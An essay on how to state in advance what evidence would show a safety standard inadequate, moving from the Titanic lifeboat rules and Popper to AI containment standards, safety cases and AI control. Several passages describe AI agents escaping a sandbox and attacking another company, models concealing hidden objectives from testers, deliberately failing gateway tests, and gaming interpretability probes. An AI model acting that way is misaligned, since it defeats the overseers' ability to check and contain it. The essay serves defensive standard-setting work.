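# How to state what would show an AI safety standard to be insufficient

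## What a safety standard claims and what would refute it

A safety standard is a set of requirements for keeping some risk at an acceptable level. The requirements may appear in a law, an official code, a technical standard or a company's own rules. In artificial intelligence (AI), the company rules are called frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Whoever issues a standard claims, often without writing it down, that those who meet the requirements are safe enough. To test this claim, people need to decide what would count against it before the evidence arrives, because afterwards someone can explain away almost any failure.

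When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, British rules from 1894 set the number of lifeboats by a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its size, and the highest category was "10,000 and upwards". The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry calculated in *Board of Trade's Administration* what the rules required of the *Titanic*, at 46,328 tons. Sixteen boats, plus the extra boats or rafts required on emigrant ships, came to 9,625 cubic feet, enough for 962 people at ten cubic feet each. The ship had boats for 1,178 people, but 2,201 were on board and it could lawfully have carried 3,547. Even with every boat full, 1,023 of those on board would have had no place.

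The boat rules did not cause the sinking, which the Wreck Commissioner's *Report of a Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Attending the Foundering* (Mersey, 1912) attributes to a collision with an iceberg at excessive speed. *Points in the Findings*, a newspaper summary of the report, gives the number saved as 711, so the boats had room for several hundred more people than were saved. The rules were still insufficient, because a lifeboat rule exists to stop people drowning for want of a boat, and a ship that more than met this one put to sea with boats for about half the people on board.

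### Conformity and adequacy

Conformity means meeting a standard's requirements. A standard is adequate if meeting them keeps risk at the promised level. The *Titanic* conformed to the lifeboat rules, but the rules were inadequate. People who defend a standard may be making a sufficiency claim, that whoever conforms is safe enough, or a necessity claim, that whoever does not conform is not safe enough.

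A falsification condition is an observation, named in advance, that would show that meeting the standard does not keep risk at the promised level. For the boat rules, it could have been "a ship meets the table but has fewer places in its boats than people on board." This could be checked without waiting for a shipwreck. In 1886, a committee of Board of Trade officials did the calculation for the older law and found that a ship leaving with 1,000 passengers and 200 crew had to carry boats for only 216 of them.

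Conforming or not, with harm or without, gives four combinations.

| | Harm occurs | No harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| **The system conforms** | Evidence against the sufficiency claim, and a refutation if the promise was that no conforming system would ever cause harm | Fits an adequate standard, and equally an inadequate one that events have not yet tested |
| **The system does not conform** | No evidence about sufficiency; fits the necessity claim without proving it | Looks like evidence against the necessity claim, but the harm may still come |

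People most often misread the clean record of conforming systems. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board of Trade's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why the lifeboat table had not changed while ships more than tripled in size. His reasons included stronger hulls, agreed routes and wireless, but he began with the casualty record. He said this was the safest mode of travel in the world, and he thought the state should not impose regulations on it "as long as the record was a clean one". In 1886, officials had noted the same trade's "remarkable immunity from loss of life" but still called its boats quite inadequate, because they had compared the boats' capacity with the number of people aboard. The record Chalmers cited could have been due to luck rather than a good rule.

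### Popper's criterion

The idea that a claim should be refutable by evidence comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1919 he was trying to say what separates science from pseudo-science, and Popper (1957), in *Science*, describes two experiences that led to his answer. He told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child's case, and Adler explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theory would fail to explain. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight bends near the sun, and the astronomers who photographed that year's eclipse might have found that it did not. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events and is wrong if one of them happens. His chapter *Falsifiability*, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls the statements that contradict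 a theory its potential falsifiers, and defines a theory as falsifiable if it has at least one.

Popper also saw that a theory's defenders can always save it after the fact by adding an assumption or reinterpreting a word. He therefore held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", as quoted in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. Writing about computer security, Herley and van Oorschot add in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that having to name the contrary evidence also forces people to make vague claims precise. They concede that scientists can find it hard to agree on what counts as a falsification, and that Popper first called Darwinism untestable and later took it back. For safety standards, a modest version of the criterion is enough. A regulator should be able to find out that a rule does not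 work, even if the question of what counts as science remains unsettled.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applied Popper's test to security advice of the form "you must do X", using passwords as the main example. His argument also works for safety standards with little change. If C is the set of systems that conform to the standard and S is the set of systems that will never cause the harm, the sufficiency claim is that C lies inside S, and the necessity claim is that S lies inside C.

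Everyone can see that a system is outside S when it causes harm, but no observation shows that a system is inside S, because a system that has caused no harm so far may still cause harm later. Herley mentions that he has used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show that the password is secure.

A single system that is in C but outside S refutes the sufficiency claim, because an audit can establish that it conforms and an accident can establish that it is unsafe. Refuting the necessity claim would require a system that is in S but outside C. Nobody can observe that a system is in S, so no observation can refute that claim. People can easily slide from the refutable claim to the irrefutable one. Suppose that random passwords of more than forty characters resist guessing. Someone who then says that no shorter password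 will do has made a much stronger claim, which no observation could contradict.

Herley considers two ways around the difficulty. The first is to replace "secure" with a list of design goals, since an inspector can check whether a system meets them. But an attacker may use a method that the list left out, so we can still refute the claim that meeting the goals is enough to avoid harm, but not the claim that meeting them is necessary. The second is to ask whether harm *can* happen instead of whether it *will*. This does not help, because nobody can observe that an event is impossible.

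He concludes that security requirements keep growing, because a new or even speculative attack can justify adding one, but no observation can justify removing one. Useless measures pile up, and nobody can rank them because their benefits haven't been measured. It may even become impossible to satisfy all the requirements together. For example, using a different password for every account protects each account against a breach at another, but a person with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits would have to remember 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 places of pi.

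### Whether the ratchet can turn back

Under Herley's argument, a prediction of harm is irrefutable only if it has no deadline. If a security officer claims that within a year thieves will break into every account with a six-letter password, the claim is refuted if even one such account isn't broken into by the end of that year.

This does avoid the difficulty, but the result is of limited use because few people believe the claim it refutes. Sensible supporters of a requirement believe that it makes harm less frequent, and one lucky case has no bearing on that. The result also holds only for the period observed, so uneventful years with ships of 12,000 tons are weak evidence about ships of 46,000 tons.

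Comparing systems that meet a requirement with systems that do not looks more promising. If both groups come to harm equally often, the requirement would seem useless. Herley gives three reasons why its supporters need not accept that conclusion. First, some measures matter only when another has failed. His example is lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Second, attackers adapt, and may leave one weakness alone because another is easier to exploit. Third, some harms are so rare that the comparison has no statistical power. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, an investigator would have to follow millions of users for several years to see any difference.

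All three points are fair, but a supporter who can invoke them after every disappointing result has made the claim irrefutable again. Herley's remedy is to state first the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For lifeboats, that might be when a ship founders slowly in moderate weather. If ships with a place for everyone lost as many people in such sinkings as ships without, the requirement would have failed a test that its supporters had agreed to. Even then, conforming and non-conforming groups usually differ in other ways. The officials of 1886 noticed that "liberal and careful" owners carried far more boats than the law required. Careful owners presumably also post better lookouts, so a lower death toll on their ships would not show that the boats were the cause.

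Historically, "never removed" is too strong. In IEEE's 2017 interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley himself says that experts got much of the password advice wrong and realised it only after decades. Rule 12 of the British boat rules halved the requirement for additional boats on ships with efficient watertight compartments, so regulators could also relax a requirement because of an engineering argument. In February 1911 the Board's principal ship surveyor, Mr. Archer, proposed to widen that concession. After the disaster he told the inquiry that he would abolish it, which is an example of the ratchet. Yet the table's requirements had not increased in the eighteen years before the disaster, although ships kept growing. Herley's logic determines which observations could justify a change, but cost, habit and the last disaster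 strongly influence whether anyone makes it. The part of his conclusion that still holds is that no evidence will oblige anyone to drop a requirement unless somebody has said beforehand what that evidence would be.

### The asymmetry in formal terms

Mathematical logic gives a sharper version of the same asymmetry. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, take a program P and a rule about what it must never do. Write Viol(P, x, s) for the statement that P, run on input x for s steps, has broken the rule. Anyone can check such a statement by running the program for that long. P is unsafe if there is some input and some number of steps for which the check finds a violation:

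∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s).

P is safe if no input and no number of steps produces one:

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s).

Logicians call a statement of the first form Σ1 and one of the second form Π1. A single finite run that ends in a violation proves the first and refutes the second. A passed test proves only that one input caused no violation within the number of steps it ran, and any finite list of passed tests leaves other inputs untried.

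Better testing tools do not remove the gap. Under mild assumptions about the rule, Kang and Kim prove that any computable procedure that proposes inputs, checks them and eventually stops will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. This holds whether the procedure tries inputs in order or uses a model trained on every known attack. They apply the result to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a tested sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

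A real computer has finite memory, so one could in principle check all its states, but n bits allow up to 2ⁿ states, far too many to check in practice. This also limits what a fixed period of observation can establish, since watching a system for a year shows what it did with the inputs it met that year, but not what an adversary could have made it do with others.

The other qualification is that a proof can rule out violations in every run of a program, which tests cannot do. The usual method is to find a property that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and is incompatible with any violation. But such a proof shows only that the program meets its written specification in a model of the machine. It does not show that the specification captures what people meant by safety, or that the model matches the real machine.

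The operating-system kernel seL4 met its stated security policy and still leaked secrets. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recounts that the kernel's developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and showed that it kept secrets according to that policy. Four years later, the Spectre attack recovered secrets from small differences in running time, which the policy had not covered.

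Requirements also differ in whether a test can refute them. In *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) treat testing as an attempt to refute the hypothesis that a system satisfies a requirement, and they characterise which requirements can be refuted when the tester sees only inputs and outputs. For example, a test can refute the requirement that a system shut down within ten seconds of a command, but no finite test can refute the requirement that it shut down eventually, because it might still do so after the test ends.

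### Outcome, design and management standards

The strength of a sufficiency claim depends on what the standard prescribes. An outcome standard prescribes a result, such as a limit on how many users a product may injure each year. A design standard prescribes features, such as the sixteen boats required by the table of 1894. A management standard prescribes a way of working. The company must list its hazards, decide how to treat them, keep records and review its decisions.

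An outcome standard can hardly be met and still be inadequate. If it requires avoiding the harm itself, a product that injures too many users has not conformed, and the failure counts first against the maker or whoever certified the product in advance. The standard can still be inadequate if it permits too many injuries or if the required result is only a stand-in for preventing the harm (minutes to clear a ship in harbour, for example, instead of lives saved at sea).

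A design standard is easier to inspect, since anyone can count boats. It also makes a strong claim, that the features it requires are enough, and one conforming ship without enough lifeboat places refutes it. Its weakness is that it goes out of date. The largest emigrant steamer afloat in 1894 was the *Lucania*, at 12,952 tons, and inspectors kept applying a table drawn up for ships of that size to ships more than three times as large.

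The promise about results is weakest in a management standard. Two companies can follow the same procedure, list the same hazards and choose very different levels of protection, and both will conform. In Popper's terms, such a standard rules out skipped reviews and missing records, but not drownings. When harm occurs, an auditor may find that the company took every prescribed step, and the standard's supporters can reply that no procedure removes all risk. A modern auditor might well have passed Chalmers's review of the boat table. He "considered the matter very closely from time to time", weighed casualties, construction, routes, wireless and crewing, and left the table unchanged.

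Management standards suit fast-changing technology such as AI better than fixed tables do, because they require companies to reassess as designs change. But evidence can contradict a management standard only if its procedure comes with a stated result, such as a level of harm that companies following it will stay below.

### Promised rates of harm

That level is seldom zero, since most safety standards are meant to keep harm rare, not to prevent all of it. The House of Commons committee that studied lifeboats in 1887 wanted enough boats and other gear for everyone on board "in moderate weather", but accepted that in bad weather many ships could not carry, man and launch enough ordinary boats for all. A drowning in a gale would not have proved the committee wrong. Similarly, if a standard claims at most one serious failure in 10,000 years of operation, a failure in the first year is alarming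 but does not contradict the claim. A single failure refutes the claim that no conforming system will ever fail, but it only weakens a claim about rates. Judging how much it does so requires counting failures over a known amount of use and comparing them with the claimed rate.

Popper conceded in *Falsifiability* that a few stray observations will hardly lead anyone to reject a theory, but an effect that others can reproduce will. Failures of safety standards also differ in whether they would recur. The *Titanic* was one sinking in a trade with a very good record, but its shortage of boats was a much worse sign for the standard, because any full ship of that size that met only the legal minimum would have had boats for 27 percent of its people on every voyage. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry reasoned similarly, from evidence that was available before the ship sailed. It held that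 boats prescribed in 1894 for ships of 10,000 tons and upwards could not have remained sufficient in 1910, when shipyards were building vessels of 45,000 tons. It also noted that some owners already carried more boats than the rules required and that the Board had begun to consider a revision.

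## Writing the standard's claim so that evidence can contradict it

Suppose a standard for AI developers says "agents in training shall be adequately contained." An agent is an AI model that can act through software tools, for example by running programs or opening web pages. If an agent escapes from its training environment and breaks into another company's computers, the standard's supporters can reply that the containment was not adequate, so the developer did not conform. They can say this about any escape because "adequately" makes conformity depend on the outcome, so no escape could show that a developer had met the requirement and that the requirement was too weak.

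In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. Drafters of a standard can do the same. In an invented example, the drafters of a containment standard replace its sentence about adequate containment with a promise that, under the standard's controls, there will be at most 1 unauthorised external action per 10,000 agent runs in a year. Before anyone can test that promise, the drafters have to settle seven things in this order: the harm, the systems and uses covered, the level of risk, the period, what counts as conforming, the assumptions behind the promise, and the observations that would contradict the promise or an assumption.

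### What the promise covers

The standard's claim defines the harm first because the rest of the claim depends on counting it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask whether a badly specified goal in an AI system becomes a hazardous event when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when someone could foresee deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. If drafters leave such questions open, people will answer them after an incident, when they already know which answer suits them.

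In the invented standard, an unauthorised external action is any connection from an agent to a computer outside the training environment, unless the developer approved that address before the run. The drafters deliberately included harmless visits to a weather site as well as attacks, because unapproved connections are easy to recognise and come before most serious damage. Attempts that the controls block do not count. One agent can open thousands of connections in a minute, so the drafters count each run once, however many unauthorised connections it made. They also set a minimum length for a run, because otherwise a developer could lower its rate by splitting every run into ten short ones.

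The standard covers agents still in training, including those being tested, and the tools and network settings around them. It does not cover agents that customers use. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a system's hazards lie in its environment, so it makes no sense to call a component safe by itself. For this reason, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software separately. If the standard's claim were only about "the model", its supporters could blame every escape on the network.

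The level of risk is 1 in 10,000 runs, a number chosen only for the example. A rate allows more harm as use grows. A developer with 20,000 runs a year could have two unauthorised actions and keep the promise, and a developer with 10 million runs could have 1,000. Drafters who find that unacceptable need to add a promise without a rate, for example that no agent will gain access to another organisation's systems. A single break-in by a conforming developer's agent would refute that promise. Drafters must also say whether the rate applies to each developer, as it does here, or to all of them together, since an industry average can hide a careless company's high rate.

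The period is a calendar year. The drafters count every run that starts in that year, and they count an unauthorised action even if the developer finds it up to twelve months after the year ends. Without those extra months, a developer could keep the promise by delaying its review of the records.

### Conformity and assumptions

Next, the drafters list what a developer must do, in words that an inspector can apply before anything has gone wrong. The invented standard requires four controls:

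1. Every connection out of the training environment passes through one gateway, which blocks all addresses that the developer has not approved.
2. The gateway records each connection on a machine to which agents cannot write.
3. Agents hold no passwords or keys that work outside the environment.
4. Staff can stop all runs within ten minutes, and they rehearse this every month.

A phrase like "effective network isolation" would have the same problem as "adequately", because after an escape someone could say the isolation had not been effective. An inspector can check whether there is one gateway and when staff last rehearsed, and an escape will not change those answers.

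Even a developer that applies all four controls depends on facts that the controls do not guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They say the failures all occurred earlier, when engineers should have established that the requirements dealt with every hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Even if "all" is too sweeping, drafters should expect trouble from what they took for granted, and they can prepare by writing down each assumption with a test for it.

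| Assumption | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Every connection leaves through the gateway | A separate monitor on the outside line sees a connection that the gateway did not record |
| Approved servers do not pass traffic on to other addresses | A tester reaches an unapproved website through an approved server |
| Agents cannot take over the gateway | An agent of the kind now in training takes it over in a test |
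| New models are no better at breaking into software than those the testers used | A new model scores above a stated mark on a test of that skill |
| Staff notice unapproved connections in the records | Inspectors plant twenty such connections and staff miss more than one |

These observations remove a reason for believing the promise, and they can appear long before an escape. They don't show that the promise is false, because the year may still end with very few unauthorised actions. The drafters should therefore keep them separate from the observations that contradict the promise. With both kinds included, the central part of the invented standard would read as follows.

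> If a developer applies the four controls, then in any calendar year at most 1 in 10,000 of its agent runs in training or testing will include an unauthorised external action, and none of its agents will gain access to another organisation's systems. This claim is false if an inspector has confirmed that a developer applied the four controls and either (a) the developer's rate for the year exceeds 1 in 10,000 by more than chance would explain, or (b) one of its agents gains access to another organisation's systems.

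The number of actions that chance would explain depends on the number of runs, so the drafters would also have to set a numerical trigger.

The new wording covers less than the old sentence seemed to. An agent that quietly sabotages its successor's training without leaving the environment does not violate the new wording. The phrase "adequately contained" did not commit anyone to preventing such sabotage either, though people may feel that it covered this case. If the drafters want to cover sabotage, they will have to define it and add a separate commitment.

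### Safety cases and their defeaters

After stating the promise and the controls, a standard's writers still need to explain why the controls should be enough. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases were first formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965.

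*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the larger claim. In the invented standard, the promise is the top claim. The smaller claims are that all connections pass through the gateway, that the gateway blocks unapproved addresses and that agents cannot change the gateway. Network plans and the results of attempted break-ins are evidence, and the argument has to show why no other way out remains.

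Safety cases sometimes omit the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues object to a published AI example that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without that argument, a reader cannot tell which new findings should count against the claim.

A defeater is a specific doubt or finding that would undermine a step in the case. For the gateway, one defeater is a shared disk that computers outside the environment can also read, since an agent could leave instructions there. Engineers look for defeaters before they rely on the system. If they find one, they may answer it with more evidence, change the design or give up the claim. Listing defeaters for each step serves the same purpose as writing a falsification condition for the whole promise.

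Some claims can become false after the system is in use, so they have to be checked by continued measurement. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, does this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a named claim in the safety case, and a measurement that violates the threshold contradicts that claim. For the containment standard, one indicator could be the number of connections that the outside monitor detects but the gateway did not record, with a threshold of zero. A single unrecorded visit to a weather site would then refute the claim that all connections pass through the gateway, even though the visit harmed nobody, and the engineers would know which step had failed.

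*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a case of this kind for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues adopted these figures because the Google DeepMind case they were building on had left "severe harm" undefined.

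They then divide the 1 in 10,000 among three categories of harm. They allot 1 in 20,000 to harm that involves human malice, 1 in 40,000 to the agent's own mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 to scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim that the company does not share. The parts add up to the total only if every possible harm belongs to exactly one category, and the case lists as a defeater that nobody has tested this on harms that might fit more than one.

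The case's table of 18 defeaters is unusually frank. One defeater is that the figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation and nobody has assessed how confident to be in it. The case also claims that code checks will catch at least a share E of the harmful changes that testers plant, but nobody has chosen a value for E. Until someone does, no test result can contradict this claim, because E could always be set below the share the testers measure. Most of the evidence has yet to be gathered, and the case supports only a decision to fund further work.

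The period is also a problem, because the claim is about harm "over the next 3 months" but the definition measures harm over the whole life of the products. If the agent writes faulty code in the second month and a robot crushes someone's hand eight years later, that injury should count, since the code was written in the period the claim covers. But then nobody can finish checking the claim until the last robot is scrapped. Drafters could avoid this by promising something about the code itself, such as the number of dangerous faults that reviewers find in it within a year.

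### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case for an aircraft remains largely valid until the design changes. Lee and colleagues give reasons why relying on a safety case in this way works poorly for AI. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and keep discovering more once it is in use. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so developers can say only that the system is no worse than what it replaces. When a company builds on another firm's model, that firm may also change the model without notice.

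Some researchers have responded by proposing dynamic safety cases, which are updated while the system is in use. Lee and colleagues build on two of these proposals, dynamic safety-case management systems and checkable safety arguments, and want to link claims to live measurements. In their plan, which is still largely a design, software would update the case after each design change or test. A regulator or accredited third party would use a second tool to check whether the case was complete and whether the controls still worked, and a registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes.

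If a developer keeps updating its case by rewriting any claim that a measurement contradicts, no evidence can ever refute the case. Live measurements help only if someone sets the thresholds beforehand and the old claims stay on record. Barrett and colleagues do keep old claims on record. Their case once assumed that oversight that works on human programmers works equally well on AI agents. They withdrew this assumption because agents differ from people in speed and output, but they left it in the document, marked as withdrawn.

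They also say what happens when the system changes. If RobotCorp installs a new version of the model, alters the software around it or gives it new permissions, the agent may only propose code until it has passed the tests again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, finds a similar rule in DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. By his account, a tool's approval lapses in a new setting unless engineers show that the setting is equivalent. He wants documents that govern AI agents to state the conditions under which they expire. Zietsman is promoting his own scoring system for such documents, but the rule seems sound regardless. For the containment standard, it would mean that a much more capable model suspends the promise until testers have tried the gateway against it, instead of the promise standing until an agent gets out.

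Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that most frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, and in effect call a system safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. They write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout design, not because test flights did not end in crashes. They want safety cases to start with development and continue until the system is retired, and they warn of "paper safety", where the case becomes a document for approving what the company has already decided. A falsification condition offers some protection against this, since people who only want approval have little reason to write one, but it offers less if the same people also choose the threshold.

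### A register of falsification conditions

Janssen (2026) attaches falsification conditions to his own governance proposal in the July technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. He asks when the records of an AI agent's actions can settle a legal question of fact. In one example, one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both are allowed to do so, but information from the documents must not reach the desk. A plain log shows the reading and the sending, but not whether any information passed from the first agent to the second. Janssen's criterion is that a record can settle such questions only if it contains the legal category of the events and the relation between them, such as which message drew on which document.

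Janssen's claim is a necessity claim. Herley argues that necessity claims about safety are irrefutable because nobody can observe that a system is safe. But Janssen's claim can be tested in principle, because researchers can observe whether people answer a question correctly.

His register divides the argument into 33 numbered claims. He grades the evidence for each claim, notes how much depends on it, and states what would falsify the most exposed ones. K29, for example, is the claim that his planned experiment can distinguish the criterion from a triviality. He writes that this claim fails if the group with only action logs "resolves relational determinations as well as the typed-relational group". Three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first would see only the action log, the second would also see where each piece of information came from, and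 the third would see all of this plus the legal categories. Independent coders would establish the right answers beforehand.

This condition could be met if experts worked out the answers from the order and timing of events in a plain log. That is unlikely, because the design leaves the information they would need out of the plain log, and the instructions encourage participants to reply that they cannot tell. The condition could also be met by mistake. Janssen counts the criterion as failed if the two groups' results are "not distinguishable", and with small panels even a large difference may not be distinguishable from chance. He plans to calculate the panel size before recruiting anyone, which would help if he also states how small a difference should count as none. If the plain-log group did well, he would call the criterion "false or trivial", but these are very different verdicts. The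 experiment has not taken place, and he gives no date for it.

Other entries are almost impossible for evidence to contradict. The criterion, K4, would be false if a plain log, with no categories or relations in it, were enough to settle one of the questions. But the questions are by definition about categories and relations. Janssen also accepts a record that contains them "in functionally equivalent form", so if a log did settle a question, he could say that it must have contained them. K11 is much better. It says that no current governance framework by itself produces records that meet the criterion, so anyone can refute it by finding one that does, without running an experiment.

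The register is still more than most drafters provide. Its weak entries suggest a simple check for a safety standard, which is to have the drafters describe a possible event that would meet the condition and name the person who would notice it. For the containment standard, the event could be a connection to an unapproved address at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and the person would be whoever reads the outside monitor's records on Monday.

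### What behavioural tests cannot establish

Some people will object that the most important properties cannot be put in this form. Their main example is the absence of hidden objectives, meaning aims that a model pursues without revealing them. The May 2026 position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no test of a model's behaviour can establish that it has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective whenever testers are watching leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Better behavioural tests do not solve the problem, because they still record only what the model reveals.

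Strictly speaking, "this model has no hidden objectives" is falsifiable, since one discovery would refute it. What goes wrong is that passing the tests provides almost no support. By Bayes' rule, a passed test multiplies the odds that a model has no hidden objective by

P(pass | no hidden objective) / P(pass | hidden objective).

If models with hidden objectives always conceal them, the probability of passing the tests is 1 with or without a hidden objective, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose instead that the tests expose one in five models with hidden objectives and never flag a model without one. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has no hidden objective by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so someone who began at 50 percent should move to about 56 percent. This calculation depends on the detection rate, which researchers can measure only on models in which they have planted an objective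 themselves. Nobody knows whether objectives that arise by accident are equally easy to find.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as that a model has a capability or that its error rates for different groups of people stay within a limit. They want claims about hidden objectives and deception to be supported by evidence from inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. However, a model with a hidden objective need not be lying when someone checks, and outside verifiers seldom have the access that probes require. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are too immature to close the gap by themselves, and warn that a developer could train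 a model to satisfy the probe.

Their proposed trial shows what one can still ask of a developer. Every claim must have the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", and a verifier must be able to decide whether the model did Φ on test cases that the developer does not control. Their example of Φ is refusing detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer would support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence, an independent party would set minimum scores beforehand, and the verifier would publish the result either way. A statement that the model has no hidden objectives would not qualify, because it names no behavior for the verifier to check.

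They also say what would change their minds within two or three years. One such finding would be that evaluators "routinely catch hidden-objective failures" before release without looking inside the model. This could happen, but "routinely" needs to be expressed as a rate, which can't be calculated without counting the failures that evaluators missed. Tests with deliberately planted objectives would provide both the count and the rate.

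The drafters of a standard can instead promise a limit on harm whatever the model's objectives are. Researchers who take this approach, called AI control, assume that the model may be working against them and design its surroundings so that it can do little damage. The invented containment standard takes this approach because it counts the agent's external actions and does not assess what the agent wants. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control answers a different question from the one legislators often ask. They are right, and a gateway will not help a legislature that insists on a model without hidden objectives. But the number of escapes matters more than the motive behind them to someone whose computers an escaped agent might attack.

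Control does not entirely remove the difficulty. The containment standard assumes that agents cannot take over the gateway, and a model that wanted to escape later might fail on purpose when testers ask it to try. Testers can reduce this risk by attacking the gateway themselves, or with models trained to attack it, so that the result does not depend on the agent's honesty. They must still judge whether those attackers are at least as skilled as the agent, and the agent's own test scores are weak evidence of its skill. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that "not all important claims admit verification", and drafters can be equally open by stating in the standard that it makes no claim about the model's objectives, and that its claim about escapes holds only against attackers no more skilled than those the testers used.

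## Telling an inadequate standard from one that was not followed

Suppose an agent escapes from a training environment run under the invented containment standard and breaks into a hospital's computers. According to the standard, no agent would do this if the developer applied the four controls. The developer says it applied them and concludes that the standard is too weak. The drafters reply that the developer must have applied them incompletely. The break-in alone does not show whether the standard was inadequate or was not followed.

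A claim about one system is easier to test than a standard's claim. If an engineer says that a particular gateway blocks every unapproved address, testers can attack that gateway. A standard's claim covers every system that conforms, including those not yet built, and each developer implements the requirements in its own way. When harm follows, the requirements may be too weak, or the developer may have stopped following them. An inspector may also have passed a developer that never met them, or the requirements may depend on a fact about the outside world that is no longer true.

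### Duhem and Quine

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Pierre Duhem described the same problem in physics. A physicist who derives a prediction from a hypothesis also relies on other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

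For a standard that promises no harm at all, the prediction depends on four statements. Write R for "the requirements are enough as long as the standard's assumptions hold", A for "the assumptions hold", K for "the inspector was right that the party met the requirements" and L for "the party has kept to them since". Then

(R ∧ A ∧ K ∧ L) → no harm,

and if harm occurs, all that follows is

¬R ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬K ∨ ¬L.

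At least one of the four is false. People who want to keep R can always give up K or L instead.

A standard's defenders are sometimes right to blame a failure on the developer not following it. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by a second unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravitation. Le Verrier's defense of Newton was respectable both times because astronomers could test it by looking for a planet where he predicted one. Anyone who says "the developer cannot have conformed" should likewise make a claim that can be tested, by naming the requirement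 that the developer missed and producing evidence for this other than the break-in.

### Questions to ask after a failure

Investigators can separate the four possibilities by asking the following questions in order.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the claim cover this harm, system and period? | Go to question 2 | The event does not contradict the claim, though the claim may be too narrow |
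| 2. Did the party meet every requirement when the harm began? | Go to question 4 | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Would meeting the missed requirement have prevented the harm? | The party did not follow the standard, and the event is no evidence that the requirements are too weak. Go to question 5 | Treat the party as conforming and go to question 4 |
| 4. Did one of the standard's stated assumptions fail? | The standard is inadequate in present conditions, and the drafters know what to repair | The requirements missed something that nobody had written down |
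| 5. Had an inspector passed the party on the requirement it missed? | The conformity check is unreliable or too infrequent | The fault lies with the party, or with whoever let it operate without a check |
| 6. Do many parties miss the same requirement? | The standard is inadequate in practice, even if following it would work | The lapse was probably the party's own |

If the promise is a rate, an event that reaches question 4 counts only towards that rate. If nobody can answer question 2, the verdict on the requirements must stay open, and the missing answer is a fault in the standard's records or inspections.

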